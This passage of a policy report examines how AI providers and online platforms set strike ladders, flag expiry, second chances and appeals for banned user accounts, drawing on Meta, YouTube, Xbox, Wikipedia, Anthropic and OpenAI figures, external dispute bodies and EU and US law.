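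3. **Calculate the period and check the sample size.** If a provider sees no violations at all in n account-months, the true monthly rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that a risk is below 0.002% a month, as the last row requires, would take 150,000 account-months without a single violation. For the most serious harms, most providers will have to rely on judgement, and a later section covers which of them justify a permanent ban.
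4. **Fix the date for each flag.** The period should run from the day of the flagged activity, so that a slow review doesn't lengthen it. Deleting flags in yearly batches would repeat the unfairness of the old Swedish system. A new flag should have its own expiry date and leave the earlier ones alone, because otherwise one false positive could revive a whole history.
5. **Remove expired flags from every enforcement decision.** They should disappear from the abuse score, from reviewers' screens and from the data used to train new detectors. The provider can keep a separate copy for research, without names and out of reach of enforcement staff, to test whether expired flags still predict violations.
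6. **Tell the user the date.** Musto suggests that people may borrow more carefully if they know that a bad record will eventually disappear.
7. **Measure again after a year, or sooner if the detector changes.** If users with expired flags break the rules no more often than similar users, the provider should try a shorter period. If they do so much more often, it should find out which type of flag is responsible before it lengthens the period for everyone.

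## Choosing penalty steps and second chances: evidence from content moderation

Besides setting an expiry date for each flag, a provider has to decide what penalty the flag carries while it counts and how someone who has lost an account can get it back. Social media and gaming companies have published more about these choices than AI companies have. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, redesigned its penalties after finding that the old ones worked badly.

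### How strike ladders work

A strike ladder sets the penalty for each counted violation in advance. The usual order is a warning, followed by limits on some features, fixed-term suspensions, and removal of the account. Strikes expire, so a user who stops breaking the rules moves back down the ladder, and penalties depend on how frequently a user breaks the rules rather than on their lifetime total of violations.

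Facebook's penalties increase over many steps. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists a warning for the first strike and, for strikes two to six, limits on features such as posting in groups. The seventh strike stops the user from posting or commenting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and each later one for 30. Meta disables accounts that keep breaking its rules after that, but it doesn't clearly state how many strikes this takes. It also counts strikes on Instagram, but these restrictions apply only to Facebook.

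The counting rules matter as much as the steps. Under Meta's *Counting strikes*, every strike expires after one year, and most violations in posts more than 90 days old don't result in a strike. If Meta removes several posts at once without a separate notice for each, it may count them as a single strike. An earlier section recommended counting bursts of false flags on AI accounts the same way. Another reason this is fair is that the user had no chance to react between violations.

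YouTube has far fewer penalty steps. After a warning, the first strike stops a creator from posting for a week, and a second within 90 days stops them for two weeks. YouTube terminates the channel after three strikes in the same 90 days.

Xbox, Microsoft's gaming service, introduced an eight-strike ladder in August 2023. Strikes last six months, and serious conduct such as hate speech earns several at once. Two strikes bring a one-day suspension, four bring seven days, and eight bring a year without social features such as messaging. Wikipedia has no fixed ladder, so its volunteer administrators choose the length of each block and usually make later ones longer. Under its policy, blocks are meant to prevent damage, not to punish. An "indefinite" block stays in place unless an administrator lifts it.

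| Platform | First step | Timed penalties | Last step | Strikes expire after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Warning | Feature limits, then no posting for 1 to 30 days | Account disabled | One year |
| Instagram | Warning | No live broadcasts for set periods | Account disabled | One year |
| YouTube | Warning | No posting for one week, then two | Channel terminated | 90 days |
| Xbox (2023 rules) | Strike, weighted by severity | Suspensions of increasing length | One year without social features | Six months |
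| Wikipedia | Usually a warning | Blocks of a length the administrator chooses | Indefinite block | No strikes |

All of these companies can also skip the ladder for severe violations.

How strict a penalty ladder is depends on how quickly strikes expire as well as how many it allows. A YouTube creator who got two strikes in every 90 days would collect about eight a year and never lose the channel, though they would be unable to post for three weeks out of every 13. On Facebook, eight strikes in a year would lead to a three-day block. But someone who got three strikes in a single month after the warning would lose their channel on YouTube and only a few features on Facebook. A ladder with few steps and a short expiry period is therefore hard on people whose strikes come close together, such as AI users who rephrase a refused request several times in an afternoon.

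### Why Meta moved its long blocks to later steps

Before 2023, Facebook quickly imposed long penalties, such as 30-day blocks on posting. In *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*, Bickert (2023) explains that Meta gave this up because the blocks frustrated people who had made honest mistakes and taught them little about the rules. One of Bickert's examples is a user who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend out to dinner. Under the new system, restrictions on posting typically start at the seventh violation, after several warnings and explanations.

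Long early blocks also sometimes let bad actors stay on Facebook for longer, according to Bickert. Users can't collect strikes while they are blocked. Suppose someone breaks the rules every day and is five strikes away from removal. Without blocks, they would be removed in five days, but if each strike brings a 30-day block, removal takes about four months.

Expiry can make this worse. If each strike brings a block of D days and strikes expire after W days, a user can never have more than W/D active strikes, rounded up. With 30-day blocks and 90-day expiry, the maximum is three, so if a team set removal at four strikes, no user would ever reach it. This is worth checking before launch, because different people often set the two numbers.

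Meta expected the change to have no material effect on the amount of harmful content on Facebook, because it still removed violating posts. An AI provider is in a similar position for many minor violations. Blocking a request prevents the harm from that request whether or not the account gets a strike, so leniency towards the account adds little risk. The risk is greater where the classifier misses many harmful requests, because only a penalty on the account would stop those.

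### What low reoffence rates can prove

The companies' own figures suggest that most people who receive a light penalty don't come back for a second. All three of the main figures are now several years old:

- **YouTube, 2019:** 94% of those who received a first strike never got a second, according to YouTube (2019). This describes the system before YouTube added a warning below the first strike.
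- **Xbox, 2022:** fewer than 1% of players received a temporary suspension, and one-third of those received another.
- **Facebook, 2023:** nearly 80% of users with few strikes didn't break the rules again in the next 60 days, as Bickert reports.

These numbers can't fairly rank the three systems, because YouTube counts second strikes over an unlimited period, Facebook counts any new violation over two months, and Xbox starts with people who had already been suspended.

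The figures also don't show that the penalty caused the good behaviour. Suppose a company warns 1,000 users and the warning changes no one's behaviour. The invented numbers below show what the company would record over the next 60 days if its detector caught 80% of real violations.

| Why the user got the warning | Users | Leave the platform | Break the rules again | Recorded as reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
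| The detector made a mistake | 300 | 0 | 0 | 15, all false positives |
| The user broke a rule by accident | 400 | 0 | 40 | 32 |
| The user broke a rule on purpose | 300 | 60 | 192 | 154 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **60** | **232** | **201** |

The company could truthfully report that 80% of warned users did not reoffend, even though four out of five deliberate violators who stayed kept breaking the rules. The rate is high because most warned users were unlikely to reoffend even without a warning. More false positives from the detector can raise the rate further, so it is a poor measure for a provider trying to find its own mistakes.

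To learn whether a penalty works, a provider should randomly assign two versions of it for the same type of minor violation, such as a bare warning and a warning with an explanation. It should count people who leave separately from people who reform, and have reviewers confirm new violations, as in the trial restoration described earlier. About 900 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reoffending from 20% to 15%. None of the three figures above came with such a comparison.

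### Training that removes a strike

Meta and YouTube both let users clear a first violation by taking a short lesson on the rule. On Facebook and Instagram, the user sees one button to appeal and another to remove the warning. Finishing the lesson deletes the strike and any restrictions that came with it. Meta limits the offer to once in 12 months and excludes the most serious violations, such as sexual exploitation and the sale of high-risk drugs, according to its *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies*.

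From 12 January to 10 April 2025, about 7.1 million Facebook users opened a notice offering a lesson that would clear their record, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025). Of these, 2.6 million started the lesson and 2.1 million (roughly 30%) completed it. On Instagram, 730,000 users opened the notice and 290,000 (roughly 40%) completed the lesson. The lesson takes minutes and needs no reviewer, so it is a strong option for letting users out of a low-trust state.

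It is less clear whether the lesson changes behaviour. Meta says that people who removed their first strike became less likely to break the same rule again, but the only figure it gives is a 15% increase in people who felt they understood its policies and enforcement better. People who choose to take a lesson are probably more cooperative than people who ignore it, so they might have behaved better anyway.

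In the survey at the end of the lesson, nearly half of the Facebook respondents said they hadn't known the rule, which is the problem the lesson is meant to solve. But more than 35% on Facebook and more than 36% on Instagram chose "You misunderstood my post". Some of them were surely wrong. The rest took a lesson on a rule they had not broken, perhaps because it was quicker than an appeal. They got their clean record back but used up their one chance for the year, so a second false positive a month later would stay on their record. A provider that copies this design should check these answers for signs of a faulty detector, and give the chance back to anyone whose strike turns out to have been a mistake.

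YouTube attaches more conditions. *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* explains that the training lifts the warning only if the creator doesn't break the same policy for 90 days. The training is optional, but YouTube presents it as the way to make the warning expire. Under older rules from 2024, YouTube may also bar repeat offenders from future training. A strike, though the heavier penalty, expires without any action by the creator, while a warning may stay on the channel of someone who never noticed the training. An auditor who looked only at the severe penalties would miss this problem. A simple fix would be to let the warning expire by itself after a longer period.

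### Coming back after a ban

For a long time, YouTube did not allow creators whose channels it had terminated to start again. In October 2025 it began a pilot programme that lets some of them request a new channel one year after termination. YouTube considers how severe or persistent the violations were, and creators terminated for copyright violations are not eligible. Those who are approved start without their old subscribers. Termination is therefore no longer necessarily permanent for some creators, but how much the programme helps them depends on how many requests YouTube approves.

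Wikipedia has had an informal version for much longer. Under its "standard offer", an editor with an indefinite block stays away for at least six months without using other accounts, promises to avoid the behaviour that led to the block, and gives the community no new reason to object. Other editors then usually support a return, but it isn't guaranteed. Six months without misconduct prove little by themselves, because a blocked editor has no opportunity to misbehave on the site. But blocked editors can usually still contribute to Wikipedia's sister projects, and the community can consider good work there when deciding whether to let them return.

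The promise is hard for innocent editors, who can't sincerely promise to stop doing something they never did and may look unrepentant if they keep arguing about the original block. Google's self-certification checkbox has the same problem. A fair second-chance form asks what the user will do from now on, which innocent and guilty people can both answer, and leaves the question of guilt to the appeal.

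Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, studied what Wikipedia editors did after their first temporary block expired. Some returned and followed the rules, some reoffended, and some left. A reoffence rate alone would count those who left as successes, although each may be a lost contributor for Wikipedia. What editors did after the block was related to their own characteristics and to whether they saw the block as fair and justified.

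That relationship is only a weak reason to explain penalties. People who intend to keep breaking the rules may also be quicker to call any block unfair, in which case a better explanation wouldn't stop them. Because the study used blocks that administrators had chosen to impose, it can't distinguish this from the possibility that feeling unfairly treated leads people to break the rules again.

### The Oversight Board's first decision on a banned account

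For years, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, had no authority over account bans. It took its first such case in January 2026, after Meta asked it to review a ban from the previous year. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, is the most detailed public examination of a strike ladder failing to change someone's behaviour.

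Meta referred five posts from the Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) dates the posts to between December 2024 and July 2025. Two showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. A third used a sexual insult against her and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. The other two directed an anti-gay slur at politicians and showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, with a call to deport them.

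Meta acted on the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there. After her first complaint, staff removed the sexual insult and added a strike. After the second, they found the two bullseye posts and disabled the account permanently, along with others linked to the same man. By then the account had nearly enough strikes for Meta to remove it anyway.

Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction stopped the man from broadcasting live but still let him post. His violations were in ordinary posts, so the restrictions did little to prevent them. According to the Oversight Board, Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its policies, and live broadcasting is open only to users with more than 1,000 followers, many of whom never use it.

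The ban came from a process separate from the penalty ladder, which Meta uses for violations it considers "egregious", such as posts that pose severe safety risks. One such violation is enough for permanent removal, so the Oversight Board calls the process "one and done". Staff decide these cases individually, using factors as broad as "user behavior and recent activity".

The Board upheld the ban. It found that the bullseyes were credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouraged others to do so, and that nothing suggested they were figurative. It also found that the large following made harm more likely. Neither post contributed anything to public debate that might have justified leaving it up. The Board also counted it against the man that he had kept breaking the rules despite repeated warnings and restrictions. It concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep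 the journalist safe.

The reasoning is weakest where the Board treats the ten restrictions as evidence that the man didn't respond to escalating penalties. Elsewhere, the Board doubts that a ban on live broadcasts would influence anyone who posts. If that doubt is right, the restrictions are weak evidence about him. The many warnings are better evidence, and the threats alone probably justified the decision, since the Board says the earlier record was relevant but did not settle the case.

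The Oversight Board criticized Meta for having no option for egregious violations between a permanent ban and its ordinary series of escalating penalties. When there are mitigating factors, the Board suggests a long suspension with an end date, which would protect people and give the user a chance to reform. For ordinary violations on Instagram, it suggests a read-only mode that stops the user from posting for a set time. McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the penalties are "not sufficiently graduated" and that most large platforms have similar problems.

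The Board also found that Meta's slowness had been unfair to both sides. The journalist remained in danger, and the man lost chances to learn earlier that he had gone too far, because staff dealt with several of his violations only in the final review. The Board also criticised the rules because users can't easily tell an "egregious" violation from one that earns a "severe" strike, and because Meta's *Disabling accounts* page mentions 30-day restrictions after five strikes, while the ladder described above sets them at ten. Both pages still had their old wording in the summer of 2026, after the decision.

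More than 750 people submitted comments that met the Board's terms, and many said Meta had banned them without a reason they could understand. Like the forum complaints about Google, these comments can't show how often Meta gets bans wrong.

Meta welcomed the decision and promised initial responses to the Board's recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. But because the case was a pilot, the Board had issued only guiding principles, which don't carry the 60-day response deadline that formal recommendations do. It was unclear whether Meta would change much, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Meta does not appear to have announced new intermediate penalties since.

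A second case may put more pressure on Meta. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), announced on 2 December, concerns an Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture, but had posted nothing else. After two users reported the account, a reviewer removed the picture. In response to that same review, Meta also added a severe strike, limited the account's features and disabled it permanently. Meta argues that a profile picture shows what an account is for. An obvious middle step would have been to lock the account until its owner changed the name and picture, and the Board will have to decide whether that would have been enough.

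### Building a ladder for AI accounts

An AI provider that adopts strikes has to choose how many a user may collect before removal. The table covers the heavy user and the specialist from earlier sections, who get 0.1 and 0.55 false flags a month, and the abuser, who has four detected violations a month. It assumes that every false flag becomes a strike that lasts a year and that nobody loses access before the last step.

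| Strikes before removal | Heavy user removed within a year | Specialist removed within a year | Average time to remove the abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 96% | 3 weeks |
| 7 | 0.03% | 49% | 7–8 weeks |
| 10 | Almost zero | 13% | 11 weeks |

A few extra penalty steps solve the problem for the heavy user, but each extra step helps the specialist only a little. Allowing ten strikes instead of three also gives the abuser more than three times as much time. If the system detects only one violation in four, the abuser commits about 40 violations by the tenth strike.

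Reviewing strikes works better than raising the limit. Suppose the limit stays at three strikes, but a reviewer reads the flags before the account is removed and discards 80% of the false ones. The specialist's risk of removal falls from 96% to about 15%, almost as low as with a ten-strike limit, and the abuser still loses access after three weeks. The reviewer needs to check an account only when it reaches the limit, deleting any mistaken strikes and removing the user only if three remain.

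The steps between a warning and a permanent ban should restrict whatever the user misused. A provider that suspects someone of cyber misuse could withhold only advanced cybersecurity answers, first for a week and then for a month. This would avoid Instagram's mistake of taking away a feature unrelated to the violation. When a violation is serious but the user's intent is in real doubt, the provider needs a long suspension that ends on a fixed date, so that its reviewers have an option other than a warning or a permanent ban.

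Each penalty should come with a message that names the conversation, the rule, the penalty, the date it ends, the next penalty and the way to challenge it. The Oversight Board asks for most of this, and for a page where users can still see their record after a ban. It also wants companies to publish the thresholds for each penalty. Users who know that one more mistake will close their account have a reason to be careful. In an AI product, an abuser who knows the limit can stay one strike below it, but the number of strikes is much less useful to an attacker than the classifier's threshold, which the provider can keep secret.

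The requirements for a second chance should depend on why the person lost access. Someone who didn't know a rule needs a short lesson, and someone who connected a forbidden tool needs to disconnect it. For deliberate but minor abuse, a fixed wait followed by limited access makes sense, because a lesson is too easy to click through. Someone the detector flagged by mistake should need only a correction.

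The provider must also decide which penalty step a returning user starts on. If they start on the last step, any new flag within a year closes the account again. Even if they do nothing wrong, the heavy user then has a 70% chance of losing the account, and the specialist is almost certain to lose it. Starting them three strikes from removal cuts the heavy user's risk to 12%, but the specialist's risk is still 96% unless a reviewer checks the strikes first.

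## Designing appeals that can correct mistakes

For many banned users, an appeal is the only way to regain access. Anthropic regularly publishes figures on its bans and appeals. These figures show how many people appeal, but not how many were banned by mistake.

### What Anthropic's ban figures reveal

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, or about 3.5% of bans. It overturned 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of appeals and roughly 0.4% of all bans (Anthropic, 2026).

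| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals ÷ bans | Overturned ÷ appeals | Overturned ÷ bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

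In the latest period, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why overturned bans rose faster. Its detectors may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more careful, or it may have reversed a large batch of bans after finding a single fault.

The periods may not be fully comparable either. The first two updates (both Anthropic, 2025) mention only breaches of the Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. Since the update for late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic has also listed breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so the later totals may include kinds of ban that the earlier ones left out.

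These percentages don't measure how many bans were mistakes. More than 96% of account bans are never appealed. Many of those accounts may be fakes that a script opened in bulk, or may belong to people in unsupported countries who know why they lost access. Others may belong to legitimate users who missed the notice, couldn't log in or didn't expect an answer. The periods for bans and appeals also don't match exactly, since a user Anthropic bans in June may appeal in July. Reviewers can also uphold a mistaken ban or reverse a correct one.

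Two invented scenarios both fit the latest figures, if correctly banned users sent the rest of the appeals:

| | Accurate bans, good appeals | Inaccurate bans, poor appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly banned users | 60,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of them who appeal | 80% | 10% |
| Share of those appeals that succeed | 87.5% | 42% |
| Overturned bans | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of all bans that are mistakes | 0.5% | 8.8% |

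A provider that cites a low number of reversals as proof of accuracy could be in either column.

### Measuring mistakes with a random audit

To find the real error rate, a provider can use the random sample of restricted accounts described earlier, with reviewers who don't know which users appealed. Since most of the sample might otherwise be obvious fakes, it makes sense to sample different kinds of account separately and then combine the results:

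e = w₁ · e₁ + w₂ · e₂

Here e is the overall error rate, w₁ and w₂ are each group's share of all bans, and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates that reviewers find in each group.

Suppose 80% of bans fall on accounts that did almost nothing before the ban, and 20% on accounts with a paid plan or at least a month of use. Reviewers check 1,000 bans from each group and find two mistakes in the first and 50 in the second. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.16%, with a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points. For 11.4 million bans, that would mean about 132,000 wrongly banned users. If appeals had restored 42,000 of them, they would have corrected 32% of the mistakes. This percentage is the best single measure of an appeal system, but the provider can't calculate it from appeals alone.

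When wrongful bans are rare, reviewers' mistakes can greatly distort an audit's count of them. If reviewers misjudged just 1% of correct bans, the audit would report about 114,000 wrongful bans even if the company had made none. Two people should therefore judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The provider should also include unmarked cases with known answers to measure how often its reviewers are wrong.

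The provider has to run the audit before it deletes the conversations. When it finds a wrongful ban, it should restore the account without waiting for an appeal. A second sample, drawn only from rejected appeals, would show how often reviewers reject valid ones.

### When the provider already knows it made a mistake

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pingoru's copy of the page, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and confirmed the wrongful suspensions just under two hours later. By 19:09 it said it had restored access, but two hours later it reported finding more affected users. It closed the incident the next morning, 16 hours and 50 minutes after the incident began.

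This correction was fast and didn't require users to appeal. OpenAI also emailed the people affected and worked to resolve problems with their subscriptions and credits. But some people who said they belonged to the affected group still had their accounts closed.

One user, Madbaron (2026), describes in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* appealing at once and being automatically rejected. According to this user, people who waited got their accounts back, while those who had already lost an appeal did not. An email that the user attributes to OpenAI support says that staff can't override or review a final decision, and acknowledges how frustrating this is for someone who appealed before the broader fix.

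OpenAI's staff replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually. Madbaron's own account partly supports them, because the user thought the ban fell on a Thursday and the mass suspension was on Friday, 5 June. OpenAI may therefore have been right about this case, although its staff gave the wrong month for the incident.

The date less easily explains rvarella's case in *Account Deactivated*. This user reports receiving the ban email on 5 June, then an automated rejection. OpenAI's staff confirmed the known fault and suggested a second appeal, which the user said the system wouldn't accept. Staff then wrote that the review's outcome was unchanged and that they couldn't say more about the decision. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, another user, Kanon0917, gives the time of the ban as 17:53 UTC on 5 June, more than an hour after OpenAI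 had first marked the incident as resolved. Kanon0917 also describes days without a reply.

None of these users has proved that they followed the rules. Outsiders can't tell which bans came from the fault, but OpenAI can if it kept the version records recommended in an earlier section. When a provider suspects a fault, it should stop sending automatic rejections until it knows the cause. It should then recheck every ban from the faulty version, including those issued before the first complaint and those already upheld on appeal. It should also reopen a rejected appeal when there is new evidence that the reviewer didn't have.

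Google mistakenly suspended Noah Dunnagan in November 2026 and lifted the suspension within a day of his viral post, as described in the audit of restrictions. Sharma reports that Dunnagan said he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity when Google disabled his account. A second developer, Ed Andersen, then posted that a frozen Google Payments account had stopped his advertising income and YouTube earnings. A Google DeepMind employee replied that he had contacted Andersen directly.

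Publicity has also helped users of other services regain access. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York. Hackers seized her Meta accounts, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but regained access only after The New York Times intervened.

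A public complaint brings the case to someone with the authority to review it properly. Providers could record what that person saw that the ordinary reviewer didn't. They should also compare how long it takes to correct a mistake with and without publicity. If it takes one day with publicity and two months without, the company already knows how to fix the mistake and needs to give its ordinary reviewers the same tools.

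### How users fare when someone outside the company reviews the case

People in the EU can take some disputes with online platforms to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes its work from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre began accepting disputes about account suspensions in June 2025 and soon received more of them than of any other type. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, over 5,000 of which it could consider.

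Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in fewer than 150 of these cases because the platforms rarely supplied it. Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes. When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide in the user's favour by default. These defaults made up 72% of all its decisions. But platforms don't have to follow its decisions, so a user who wins may still not get their account back.

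When Appeals Centre Europe could review a suspension, it disagreed with the platform 35% of the time. Its review has a limit that matters for AI accounts. The centre asks for the last piece of content that led to the suspension, but a ban under a strike system also depends on earlier violations. A reviewer who sees only the third of three flags can't discover that the first two were mistakes.

Another body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the figure falls to 72.1% for cases with a substantive legal review, so default decisions make platforms look less accurate than they are. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, but they also describe weaknesses that reflect poorly on it. TikTok handled content in line with User Rights' decisions about 90% of the time, but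 Meta did so only about 13% of the time. More encouragingly, platforms corrected their own decision at an early stage in 35.8% of completed cases, after seeing the user's explanation.

Rideshare drivers in Washington State have a much stronger appeals process. In 2021, Seattle gave drivers the right to challenge their removal from Uber and Lyft, and a state law later replaced the city's system. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington report, examines about 1,400 cases from July 2021 to January 2023. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80% of drivers who received help from the Drivers Union got their accounts back. The median suspension for those drivers was still 111 days.

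| Appeal process | Cases counted | Users who won | Time | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | All appeals against bans | 10.6% | Undisclosed | Internal review |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions | Fewer than 150 cases with content to review | 35% | 65 days on average, across all disputes | Non-binding |
| Seattle drivers, 2021–2023 | Drivers whom the union assisted | About 80% | Median of 111 days until reactivation | Arbitration if talks fail |

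These success rates don't show that Uber and Lyft make more mistakes than Anthropic. More than half of the Seattle cases involved minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy in place of an original. A driver who renews a licence has supplied new evidence, so reactivation doesn't mean the original decision was wrong. Lyft also objected that the researchers ignored drivers who used routes other than the resolution centre.

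Estimates of how often deactivated drivers in New York regain access depend heavily on which drivers are counted. In Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, a drivers' organisation says it won reinstatement in 90% of the cases it opened in a year. A survey by a legal advocacy group found that 95% of 154 Uber drivers who had tried to appeal were still locked out. The organisation questions whether the survey responses are genuine. Both figures could be accurate, because the organisation may choose promising cases and a survey of locked-out drivers will miss many who returned to work.

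Designers can learn more from the rules of the Washington process than from its success rate. *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (Washington L&I, 2023) describes the state's first agreement with Uber, which lets drivers appeal if they lose access for three days or more. Uber has two weeks to answer requests for information, and both sides have 30 days to settle informally. After that, Uber must show just cause in a formal process with a neutral third party.

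A driver who wins can also recover lost earnings. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) explains that the union divides the driver's earnings in the 12 weeks before losing access by 84, then multiplies the result by the number of days without access. A driver who earned $8,400 in that period and waited 111 days would be owed $11,100 before interest. Each day of delay therefore costs the company money if it was wrong. An AI provider that only restores the account doesn't have this financial incentive to resolve appeals quickly.

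Uber drivers can't use this process if the company removed them for assault, harassment, discrimination, fraud or drunk driving. That exclusion is a poor model for AI accounts. Such accusations are good reasons to keep a driver off the road during a review, but a false accusation of assault does at least as much damage as a false accusation of careless driving. Serious cases need a more careful appeal, and an AI provider can keep the account restricted until the appeal ends.

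### What the law requires

EU law contains most of the relevant duties, but each applies only to certain services or decisions. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, and the Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through an app.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it gives a restricted user |
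|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 17 | Services that store content for users | Specific reasons, including any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision |
| DSA Article 20 | Online platforms, except small firms | A free internal complaint for at least six months, which software alone can't decide |
| DSA Article 21 | Online platforms, except small firms | Access to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform |
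| DSA Article 23 | Online platforms, except small firms | A prior warning and a suspension of reasonable length, for frequent and manifestly illegal content |
| GDPR Article 22 | Companies that make significant decisions by automation alone | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, where the law permits such decisions at all |
| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | A human decision on account closure, written reasons and an answer to a review request within two weeks |

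Much of the DSA doesn't apply to an ordinary conversation with an AI model. Articles 20, 21 and 23 cover services that store users' content and spread it to the public. That may include a feature for publishing images or custom chatbots, but probably not a private chat or a typical API account. Article 17 also covers services that store content without publishing it, though it is debatable whether keeping someone's chat history is enough. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the law. A banned Claude user in the EU therefore can't assume that a dispute body will take the case.

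Article 23 is still worth copying because it requires platforms to consider the number of violations, their share of the user's total activity, their severity and, where possible, the user's intent. A simple strike counter doesn't measure that share or the user's intent. The article doesn't stop a platform from setting stricter penalties in its own terms, so it isn't a general ban on permanent closure.

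The GDPR applies broadly to AI companies, but its Article 22 covers only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Losing a free chatbot for a day probably doesn't qualify, though losing a tool that a freelancer depends on for income might. A company also can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each ban. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court wasn't considering AI accounts, but by the same reasoning an abuse score could count as the decision if staff or another company nearly always follow it.

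A dispute between Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, and the social network X shows how these rights work in practice. In October 2023, X's software flagged one of his posts as a possible breach of the company's child abuse policy. Out-Law News reports that X then made his account harder to find without telling him, and that he learned of it from other users. He asked X for his data, found the answer inadequate and went to court.

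In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Mekić in two cases against X. In the first, it ordered X to comply with his GDPR requests or pay €4,000 for each day of delay, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order covered the factors behind the automated decision. The next day, the court found that X had also broken the DSA by failing to give him proper reasons and an effective point of contact. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first award of damages under the DSA. *Shadowbanned on X* (2025) notes that Mekić brought the DSA case through the European small claims procedure, so ordinary users may be able to do the same.

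The data dispute took much longer. In April 2026, an appeal court ordered X to give Mekić extensive access to his personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). That was two and a half years after the temporary restriction. A court can clarify the rules for everyone, but few people can wait that long to have their own case explained.

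EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Its rules come closest to a complete appeal process, because they set a deadline for the reply and require a person to make the decision. They could protect someone who labels AI training data through a work platform, but not someone who pays for an AI model and uses it to do their job.

In the United States, no general federal law gives users of AI products a right to specific reasons, human review or an independent appeal. Some states let residents request their personal data, but that doesn't entitle them to have a ban reconsidered. The strongest protections cover app workers in particular places. According to Fair Work Center's *Deactivation Resources*, a Seattle law entitles app workers, including delivery drivers, to a specific reason, 14 days' notice and an appeal when an app deactivates them.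 A programmer in Seattle has no such rights against the provider of a coding agent. The law survived a challenge by Uber and Instacart in a federal appeals court in March 2026, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

### What a working appeal needs

A good appeal begins with specific reasons, like those in the penalty notice described earlier, so that the user can answer the actual suspicion. If the security tester from the earlier examples learns that the suspicion concerns a test on 3 March, the tester can send the bank's written permission for it. A notice of "cyber abuse" alone would allow only a general denial. The early corrections at User Rights suggest that platforms often reverse decisions after reading an explanation.

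The appeal also needs a new reviewer who can reach a different conclusion, because running the same classifier again will mostly repeat its mistakes. The reviewer should see the user's explanation and all the flags, and form a view before seeing the original decision.

A second reviewer is useful for catching the first one's mistakes, and two versions of the same model may share most of them. A human reviewer may therefore be useful for appeals even if, as Meta claims according to Constantin, its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. A reasonable compromise is to let software approve appeals but not reject them. It can then correct obvious mistakes quickly, and a person reads every appeal that might be rejected.

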